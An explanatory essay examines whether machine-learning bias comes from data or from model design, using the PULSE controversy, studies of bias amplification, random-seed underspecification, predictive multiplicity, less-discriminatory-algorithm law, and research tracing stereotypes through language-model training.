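Earlier in 2020, AI researchers had argued publicly about the related question of whether a learned system can add bias of its own to the bias in the data. The argument began with PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain that the program invents a new face that would look the same when blurred, because a picture of 16 by 16 pixels does not contain enough information to recover the original.

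To do this, PULSE uses StyleGAN, a network that another team had trained on photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, $z$, into a realistic face, $G(z)$. PULSE starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until

$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - I \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $I$ is the blurred picture, $DS$ shrinks the invented face to the same size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Many different faces can meet this condition.

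In June 2020 a Twitter user gave PULSE a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, objected that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

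The Gradient collected the exchange that followed. LeCun said he had never meant that data were the only cause of bias, and listed four others: the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. He still considered data the primary source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs instead of using ones designed by engineers. Maxim Raginsky replied that this needed proof. He argued that researchers normally explain learning as an interaction between data, architecture, training method and loss, and should not forget this when discussing bias.

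Another critic, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, wrote that even with training data on the whole American population, a loss that favours the average would make almost everyone look white, while one that favours the median might make more people look Black. The choice of loss does matter, but in a simple case it has the opposite effect. Suppose a blurred pixel could come from any of four faces, three with a brightness of 200 and one with a brightness of 80. The average is 170 and the median is 200, so the darker face lowers the average but doesn't affect the median.

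LeCun's Senegal test would have shown that data matter, which nobody disputed. To find out how much the rest of the system contributes, someone would have to keep the photographs the same and change the program.

Menon and colleagues, who developed PULSE, tried something close to this in a section they added to their paper. They changed the region of StyleGAN's inputs that PULSE searched, and they ran the search from many random starting points. Neither change seemed to make a difference. They also checked whether PULSE failed to find a matching face more often for some groups. It succeeded for 79 per cent of pictures of Black people and 83 per cent of pictures of white people, a gap too small to explain what users had seen. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6 per cent of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10.1 per cent were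 Black.

The artist Mario Klingemann generated more non-white faces from the same blurred picture and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Klingemann posted only a few images, and Menon and colleagues give no figures for their own test of starting points, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the bias. Even if the bias came from StyleGAN, the cause could be the photographs it was trained on, its code, or both. Networks of its type can fail to generate the rarer kinds of face in their training data, and Menon and colleagues say this may have made the bias worse.

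Even the proposed remedy was hard to classify as a change to the data or to the algorithm. LeCun suggested showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training, but one critic pointed out that this, too, is a choice about the algorithm. The same could be said of Amsterdam's reweighting, which left the records as they were and changed how much each one counted.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, an essay written in 2022, Stinson (2025) argues that the dispute confused where in a system the bias arises with who is responsible for it. The people who gathered the data can still be responsible for bias found in them, and a programmer with good intentions can still write a biased procedure.

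Stinson's plainest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than planned to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two more weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error in the data to correct. The fault lay in using alphabetical order to decide who got a teacher first when teachers were scarce.

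### When a model exaggerates the bias in its data

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, named model design choices that can hurt groups with few examples in the data, including how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any individual, usually by adding random noise. The same amount of noise distorts results more for a small group than for a large one. If noise changes a total by 50, the average for 1,000 people moves by 0.05, but the average for 10 people moves by 5.

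A model can also make an existing bias larger, which is called *bias amplification*. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) investigated when this happens. The researchers took standard collections of small pictures, randomly assigned each kind of object to a "yes" or "no" class, and inverted the colours of some pictures. The inverted pictures stood in for a social group. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, but the researchers could control how often it coincided with the "no" label.

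Suppose that 80 of 100 normal pictures are "yes" and 20 are "no", while the inverted pictures have the opposite proportions. A model gets 4 of the 80 normal "yes" pictures wrong and 10 of the 20 normal "no" pictures. It therefore answers "yes" for 76 + 10, or 86, of the normal pictures, compared with 80 in the data. If it makes the mirror-image mistakes on the inverted pictures, it answers "yes" for 14 of them instead of 20. Hall and colleagues average such differences over both groups and both labels:

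$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{a,\,t} s_{at} \big(\hat P(t \mid a) - P(t \mid a)\big)$$

Here $P(t \mid a)$ is the share of group $a$ that has label $t$ in the data, and $\hat P(t \mid a)$ is the share of group $a$ to which the model gives that label. The sign $s_{at}$ is +1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. In the example, all four terms equal 0.06, so the amplification is 0.06.

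This model answers correctly for 86 per cent of the pictures, but it gets half of the exceptions wrong and only 5 per cent of the typical cases. A perfect model would have an amplification of zero. A model that got 10 per cent of every kind of picture wrong would answer "yes" for 74 normal pictures and so reduce the bias. With these proportions, a model amplifies the bias only if it gets the exceptions wrong more than four times as often as the typical cases.

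Hall and colleagues found no amplification when inversion and label were unrelated. In between that and a perfect match, their models consistently exaggerated the link. This gives LeCun some support, since the models needed a bias in the data to exaggerate. How much they exaggerated it, though, depended on choices that belong to the code:

- **Size.** Both the smallest and the largest networks amplified more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one has room to use the inversion as well as the object.
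- **Length of training.** Amplification was strongest early on, when the networks had learned to spot inversion but not yet the objects. It then declined, with slight rises whenever the program began to change the weights in smaller steps.
- **Regularisation**, a penalty that keeps weights small. The penalty that gave the most accurate model was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer might have to give up some accuracy.

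Beyond a certain point, training on more examples reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very few examples, probably because the networks memorised chance features of the sample instead of learning the real link between inversion and label.

To test whether these patterns depended on how easy the group was to spot, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object defined the group. This time the networks reduced the bias early in training. In another test, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture was clearly more visible than the other. Developers can rarely control how easily a system recognises someone's sex or ethnicity, because that depends largely on the inputs.

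The groups were artificial and the tasks were simple, with two possible answers, so the results may not carry over to hiring or lending. Zero amplification is also a modest goal, because a model that reproduces a prejudice exactly would achieve it.

Hooker hoped that better model design would be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. To correct the data, developers must know in advance which traits cause the problem and have complete labels for those traits and their proxies. Hall and colleagues advise choosing the model size and training time that amplify bias least, but this also requires developers to know who belongs to which group. Companies often lack this information or prefer not to collect it.

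*Bias in the Machine?*, a recent paper on AI ethics, cites work by Degelin and colleagues which found that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, can intensify bias as well as reproduce it. A developer who measured amplification only in the original model would miss any that fine-tuning added.

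## Identical code and data, different random seeds

The 400 engineers each wrote different code, so it is unsurprising that they built different models from the same data. But running the same program again with a new random seed can also produce a different model from the same data. These models often score almost the same on the usual tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data, and reports that such models can behave quite differently on other data.

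### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans with two inputs: whether the borrower had held a steady job for a year, and whether the borrower had held an account at the bank for a year. By coincidence, the two answers always match: 800 borrowers had both and repaid their loans, while the other 200 had neither and did not repay. A program trained on these records calculates a score, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, in which each $x$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and approves anyone who scores above 0.5.

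Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for everyone in the records, only the sum of the two weights affects the fit, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its initial value, which depends on the seed.

| | Starting weights (job, account) | Trained weights | Job but new account | Old account but no job |
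|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, approved | 0.1, refused |
| Seed 2 | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, refused | 0.9, approved |

Testing the models on loans set aside from training would not reveal the problem, because the inputs match there too and both models get every case right. The problem appears only when the bank opens a branch in a new town, where many people have jobs but nobody has an old account.

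Near-duplicate inputs are common in real data, though exact duplicates are rare. Many genetic variants, for example, tend to occur together, so researchers who predict a trait from genes often keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues picked these variants at random 1,000 times to get 1,000 formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for other people. A formula's accuracy rank among the British hardly predicted its rank elsewhere (correlation 0.135).

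Early case counts can also leave an epidemic model underspecified. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days people stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ and when $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$, so both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15 per cent with the first pair and about 48 per cent with the second.

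### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language models

To look for underspecification in larger systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their seeds. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on deliberately degraded versions of the same photographs.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
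|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points means that the best and worst of 50 seeds will typically be about ten points apart. A developer could not have identified the best seed from ordinary test scores, which were nearly unrelated to scores on the degraded pictures. A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on the pictures with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

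The medical results are less striking. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions differed more for one of the darker skin types than chance would easily explain, but the researchers checked several skin types and call this result exploratory.

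For language, the team trained BERT, an early language model from Google, from scratch with five seeds. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. In one task the model rates how similar two sentences are. If it rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", it associates doctors with men. The team measured how closely such associations followed the share of women in each profession in the United States.

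All the models did the task about equally well, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of entirely different types, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. The more accurate models did not have noticeably stronger gender associations.

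### How this differs from a flaw in the data

D'Amour and colleagues contrast these results with a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any accurate model would learn to use them, whatever its seed, and would then fail on patients whose lesions no doctor had marked. The bank's records contain no such misleading feature, but they lack any borrower with a steady job and a new account. A few hundred such borrowers would be enough to determine the weights.

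Developers can learn something about the cause of a failure by training the system several times with different seeds. If every run fails in the same way, the cause is probably the data or the code, not the seed. If only some runs fail, the training procedure is underspecified.

Models that differ only in their random seed often share a failure or bias but vary in its strength. All 50 image classifiers lost more than half of their accuracy on pixelated pictures, about 56 points on average, so most of that failure did not depend on the seed. The seed mattered relatively more in the language experiment, but even the lowest gender correlations were clearly above zero. I think the models learned the association from the text, and the seed affected how strongly each one used it.

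### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure how much equally accurate models disagree about individuals. They take the most accurate model, $h_0$, and compare it with every model $h$ of the same kind whose error rate is at most a small amount higher, usually one percentage point:

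$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)] \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a person on whom the two models disagree and 0 for anyone else. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single rival model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one rival.

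In their smallest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and no model of the permitted kind can get more than three groups right. Four models achieve this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75 per cent accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent, because for every person one model disagrees with the other three.

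Marx and colleagues then fitted simple scoring formulas to ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, but did not test COMPAS itself. Switching to a formula that was one percentage point less accurate could change 17 per cent of the predictions, and 44 per cent of people received a different prediction from at least one such formula. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4 to 53 per cent across eight sets of records on reoffending and missed court dates. In the data on violent reoffending, it was 72.9 per cent for Black defendants and 37.2 per cent for White defendants.

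To get these figures, the researchers searched for the rival that disagreed most, and for ambiguity they ran a separate search for each person, so the figures do not measure the chance that retraining would change someone's result. When the researchers instead produced 1,100 formulas by varying a standard setting, discrepancy in the Broward County data was 7 per cent and ambiguity 10 per cent. The higher figures are still relevant to a defendant who wants to contest a prediction, since they show how often a nearly equal formula would have given another answer.

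Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement between models than the worst case allows. They used records from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, to predict who would return to prison for a new crime within five years. This measure avoids some of the problems with using arrests as the outcome. They built 78 similarly accurate models and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of these people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off, though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts.

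Singh and Castillo take this as evidence that having many good models need not make predictions very arbitrary. I think the contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it looks. The 91 per cent figure describes a typical pair of models, while discrepancy describes the worst pair. The closest equivalent of ambiguity is the share of people who did not get the same prediction from all 78 models, which was about 30 per cent. Singh and Castillo also required every model to have similar gaps in error rates between groups and to lower a prisoner's predicted risk for progress in rehabilitation, which ruled out some models whose predictions might have differed more.

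One proposed method gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. Compared with the ordinary models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 71 per cent, partly because most people do not reoffend. The training data also contained too many reoffenders, because nobody can count as a non-reoffender until five years have passed. This gives an advantage to a method that lowers every score.

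According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), Creel and Hellman suggest picking a model at random from the equally accurate ones. Marx and colleagues recommend no general solution, but they want developers to report disagreement between models as they report error rates. They also want developers to consider giving people the favourable prediction when models conflict, or not using the system at all.

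### Choosing a less discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them for other reasons, including fairness. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 60 in each group would repay. Model A wrongly refuses 5 of the men and 15 of the women who would repay, and wrongly accepts 15 men and 5 women who would not, so it approves 70 men and 50 women. Model B wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly accepts 10 in each group, so it approves 60 men and 60 women. Both models make 40 mistakes, so the bank loses no accuracy by choosing B.

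*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model almost always exists and that the law should require developers to make a reasonable search for one. This argument fits existing American law on *disparate impact*, which lets people challenge a practice that harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*). The company can answer that it needs the practice for its business, but it can still lose if the challenger shows that an alternative would serve the business as well and discriminate less.

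Laufer and colleagues identify several limits on choosing a less discriminatory model. If 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women repay their loans, a perfectly accurate model has to approve them at those rates, so the room for choice shrinks as accuracy rises. Finding the least discriminatory model is also computationally intractable in general, although they found that generating alternatives at random sometimes narrowed the gap in approval rates without reducing accuracy.

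It is harder to prove that an alternative would work on new applicants. A program could memorise the bank's old records and approve everyone who applied later. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and treat all new applicants identically, but no bank could use it. Scores on existing data therefore cannot prove that an alternative would work, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts also need to judge whether it is reasonable, for instance by considering how complicated it is.

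Singh and Castillo's results show how much can depend on the test data. Their ordinary models' false positive rates differed by about 30 points between some groups in the training data, but by only 2.5 points among the people released in 2019. That left little for a deliberate search for fairer models to improve.

The legal pressure on American lenders has since weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit. The removed test included the search for a less discriminatory alternative, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*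 (2026).

### Why averages settle while individual cases vary

There is also good evidence that training is more predictable than these disagreements suggest. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a standard collection of small photographs in 2,296 configurations, varying the seed (ten values) and other settings. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave about 150,000 models, and recorded the probability each model gave to every category for each of 50,000 training pictures. These probabilities place each model at a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, and training moves a network along a path through that space.

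The paths could have gone in almost any direction, but three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the pattern of distances between the models, and 63 per cent on new pictures. Networks with different starting weights followed very similar paths. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the others once they were trained on the true ones. Architecture made the biggest difference, and on new pictures networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistake. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that the shared paths come from the task and not from a lack of flexibility in the networks.

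This supports the view that data largely determine what a network learns, but it does not contradict D'Amour and colleagues. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on pictures like those in the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues also found that seeds made little difference to accuracy on such data. Three dimensions also leave out much detail, including much of how the networks treat any one picture.

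Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on the same photographs. Average accuracy was 94.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. But results on individual photographs could vary from network to network. Only 36 per cent of the networks classified one photograph correctly, and 61 per cent classified another correctly. If these two results were independent, 22.0 per cent of the networks would classify both photographs correctly, and 21.8 per cent did.

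Independent errors like these largely cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases, and every run gets the same 9,000 right and has an even chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Nearly every run will score within about 0.3 points of 95 per cent. But any two runs will typically differ on about 500 cases, and the result for a person among the uncertain 1,000 depends on the seed.

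The cancelling works less well for small groups. If a group has only 100 cases, ten of them uncertain, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 0.16. This may be one reason fairness measures vary so much between runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites several studies in which changing only the seed greatly changed these measures.

Some of the variation between seeds is luck on a particular test set. Jordan split the test images in half and found that the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Similarly, a developer who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups may have picked one that was lucky on that test, and needs to check it on fresh data.

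Jordan found two exceptions in which some seeds really were better than others. When the test pictures were sketches instead of photographs, the true differences in accuracy between seeds were more than seven times as large. When the larger version of BERT was fine-tuned, results had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds, ten times that of the smaller version.

Language models trained with different seeds can also have similar average accuracy but answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared models of five sizes, each trained with ten seeds. Average accuracy was similar across seeds for all but two of the 50 models, but agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally common answers, a score of 0.5 would mean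 that two models gave the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-word probabilities across seeds, using some of the same models. Early in training, the models became less alike for a time, even as all of them got better at prediction. Later the larger ones grew more similar again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they differed more after training than before it, presumably because the training data contained too few examples of those words for their predictions to converge.

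These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million weights. Since larger ones converged better, today's biggest systems might depend less on the seed. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on many standard tests still varied greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when every model saw the data in the same order. Few organisations can afford to train a much larger model ten times to check whether the seed matters less at that scale.

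### A fixed seed on different hardware

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model, because computers can round numbers differently. Summers and Dinneen showed experimentally that a change as small as a rounding error at the start of training can alter a model as much as a new seed does. Jordan confirmed this, though the result depended on how long training lasted. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes a study in which models trained repeatedly with the same code, data and seed still varied by up to 12.6 per cent on measures of fairness.

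Rounding also affects a trained model each time someone runs it. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single graphics chip usually produces the same results each time, but another type of chip may produce different ones. Some chips add numbers in a different order and also reduce their precision before multiplying them, even when the programmer has requested standard precision.

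The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains when they matter for a chatbot that always picks the most probable next word. If two words have almost equal probabilities, such as 30.001 and 30.000 per cent, a rounding error can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may diverge. A rounding error can also push a risk score from just below a cut-off to above it, though rounding in a finished model will move far fewer people across the cut-off than retraining it with a new seed would.

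## Stereotypes in language models: data, seeds and later training

Changing the seed barely affected most models' average accuracy. This fits a common view among people who train large models, that with enough training only the data matter. James Betker stated the strongest form of this view in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training image and text models at OpenAI. The post contains no measurements, but Betker had noticed that different designs of image generator, trained on the same pictures for long enough, ended up producing the same images. Betker concluded that architecture, settings and search method do not explain a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else."

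The claim is false if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs, but one did far better than the other on new pictures. Betker later narrowed the claim to large, long-trained networks with the same basic components, and explained that "behaviour" meant a model's typical responses.

Betker also offered a bet about two pairs of models. The first pair would be a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and a model of a rival design called Mamba, both trained on the same large collection of text. The second pair would be two transformers trained on different text, one of them only on Reddit comments. Training would stop for each model when it reached the same score on a standard test of knowledge. Betker expected nearly identical average responses from the first pair and quite different ones from the second.

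Requiring equal test scores makes the bet safer, because it removes some of the differences that architecture causes. The bet could still be lost, because equally accurate models can behave differently (underspecification).

### Do different models represent the world alike?

Some support for Betker comes from comparing how different models represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024 four researchers at MIT proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes a test by one of the researchers, Minyoung Huh, who fed pictures from Wikipedia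 to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. The similarity between the vision and language models' representations rose steadily with the models' ability.

Researchers cannot compare two models' lists of numbers entry by entry, so they often compare neighbours. Suppose they find the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to a picture of a dog, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to that picture's caption. If three of these captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the models score 0.3 for the dog.

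Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, thinks they are wrong. He points out that the Wikipedia captions were meant to contain much the same information as the pictures, whereas most of what people see is hard to put into words.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raise a more technical objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that common ways of measuring similarity favour big models. Measures that use all the distances between inputs give even unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the length of the lists of numbers that represent each input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

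To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, pairing the dog picture, for example, with a caption about a bridge, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still had similar sets of neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed from model to model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two sets of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is still open to interpretation.

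Even full convergence would only partly support Betker's view. It would suggest that architecture matters little, but if models trained on different data become alike, the choice of data matters less too. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Two models can both place "nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man" but differ in how often this affects their answers.

### Measuring a stereotype

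Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured behaviour more directly by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These included checkpoints from models trained with 10 different seeds and from models trained on 25 *data recipes*, or ways of choosing and mixing training text.

The tests consist of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A language model gives every sentence a probability, $P$. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence, $x^{s}$, gets a higher log probability per byte (roughly, per character) than the other sentence, $x^{a}$:

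$$\text{bias score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\log P(x_i^{s})}{\text{bytes}(x_i^{s})} > \frac{\log P(x_i^{a})}{\text{bytes}(x_i^{a})}\right]$$

The log probability is divided by the number of characters because longer sentences are usually less probable. Suppose the "lazy" sentence, with 45 characters, has a log probability of −27.0, and the "diligent" sentence, with 49, has −28.4. The "lazy" sentence is more probable as a whole, but its log probability per character is lower (−0.60 against −0.58), so this pair does not count as stereotyped.

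A score above 50 per cent means that the model favours the stereotype more often than not, but does not show how strongly. The neutral baseline is not always 50 per cent. An untrained version of the open model OLMo 2, with random weights, scored 21 per cent on pairs about religion, so the wording of the pairs must affect the result.

Bias appeared early in *pretraining*, the first and largest round of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. When an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights was trained, its score on the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs rose from 46 to 58 per cent within 20,000 steps, about 1 per cent of the run. Yahia and colleagues place all of the rapid increase within the first 6.82 per cent. The overall score then changed little, even during *post-training*, the later rounds that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

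They think models pick up stereotypes in the same way as the rest of language, by learning which words tend to occur together. To check, they counted words in samples of the training text. Let $c(v)$ be the number of times a word $v$ appears, and $c(u,v)$ the number of times a word $u$ appears within 40 words of it. For each pair they compared the stereotyped word, $v_s$, with its alternative, $v_a$. Apart from a small correction for words that never appear together, their measure comes to:

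$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{c(u,v_s)/c(v_s)}{c(u,v_a)/c(v_a)}$$

If "lazy" appears 2,000 times and "Italy" is near it 40 times, the rate is 2 per cent. If "diligent" appears 1,000 times and "Italy" is near it 5 times, the rate is 0.5 per cent. The first rate is four times the second, so $\Delta$ is 2.

At the start of training, $\Delta$ was unrelated to which sentence a model favoured. From step 2,000 onwards, OLMo 2 and another open model, Pythia, favoured the stereotype more in pairs with a high $\Delta$, even after the team adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. The link lasted through OLMo 2's later training. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the stereotypes came from the text.

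### Ten seeds against 25 data recipes

The study also allows a rough comparison between changing the seed and changing the data. The version of CrowS-Pairs used has 1,677 pairs, and a second collection, StereoSet, has 2,106.

| Bias score | Ten seeds (410 million weights) | 25 data recipes (1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, lowest to highest | 48.8–52.8% | 52.0–59.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | 1.21 points | 1.77 points |
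| StereoSet, lowest to highest | 56.6–59.5% | 59.4–63.7% |
| StereoSet, standard deviation | 0.84 points | 1.14 points |
| Physical appearance (72 CrowS-Pairs), range | 19.4 points | 15.3 points |
| Age (91 CrowS-Pairs), range | 11.0 points | 24.2 points |
| Gender (320 CrowS-Pairs), range | 4.4 points | 11.6 points |

The 19-point range for physical appearance comes from a difference of only 14 pairs, since the number in which a model favoured the stereotype ranged from 33 to 47 out of 72. Scores on such a short list vary a lot by chance. If each pair were decided by a coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of 5.9 points on 72 pairs and 1.2 on 1,677, and the standard deviations across the ten seeds match both figures. But the length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the 111 pairs about religion had a range of only 5.4 points.

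A developer cannot avoid this by picking a good seed. The seed that scored closest to 50 per cent on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' ranking kept changing during training.

Data recipes made a larger difference than seeds overall, but each recipe was trained with only one seed, so its score partly reflects that seed. If seeds matter as much for these models as for the smaller ones, the recipes account for a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on CrowS-Pairs (because $1.77^2 - 1.21^2 \approx 1.3^2$) and 0.8 on StereoSet, which is about as much as the seeds. For gender, however, the recipes clearly mattered more.

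This is some evidence against the view that only the dataset matters. But the recipes are mostly different selections of ordinary web text, and models trained on less similar collections might differ much more.

The effect of a training mixture was also hard to predict from its sources. Removing Reddit from one collection, Dolma, brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two collections did not give intermediate results either. A model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0 per cent on StereoSet, and one trained only on a collection called DCLM scored 61.9. A model trained on a mixture with three-quarters DCLM scored 63.5, compared with a weighted average of about 61.7.

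Filtering for quality had no consistent effect on the CrowS-Pairs score. When developers kept only the 10% of documents that a quality-scoring program ranked highest, the score rose by 3.7 points for one collection and fell by 1.9 for another, DCLM.

Some of these surprises may be noise. Two models trained on the same recipe with different seeds would typically differ by more than a point on StereoSet, so the mixture's extra 1.8 points may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues would need several seeds per recipe to find out. Either way, a model's bias is hard to predict from a list of its sources, because either the sources' contributions don't simply add up or chance variation is large enough to hide them. Word counts help to predict which individual stereotypes a model favours, but knowing that the text is one-quarter Dolma is far less informative.

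### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The effects of post-training on these stereotypes were modest and varied between models. The preference for stereotypes about professions strengthened by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and weakened by 8.9 per cent in Meta's Llama 3.2. In all three models tested, gender stereotypes stayed the strongest and racial ones the weakest.

Yahia and colleagues also looked at how the models produced these preferences. They added noise to the numbers representing a word such as "Italy", which disrupted the preference, and then restored the original values at one point in the network to see how much of the preference returned. Values from the model before post-training worked nearly as well in the post-trained model as its own, and vice versa. Post-training seems to have left this mechanism mostly unchanged.

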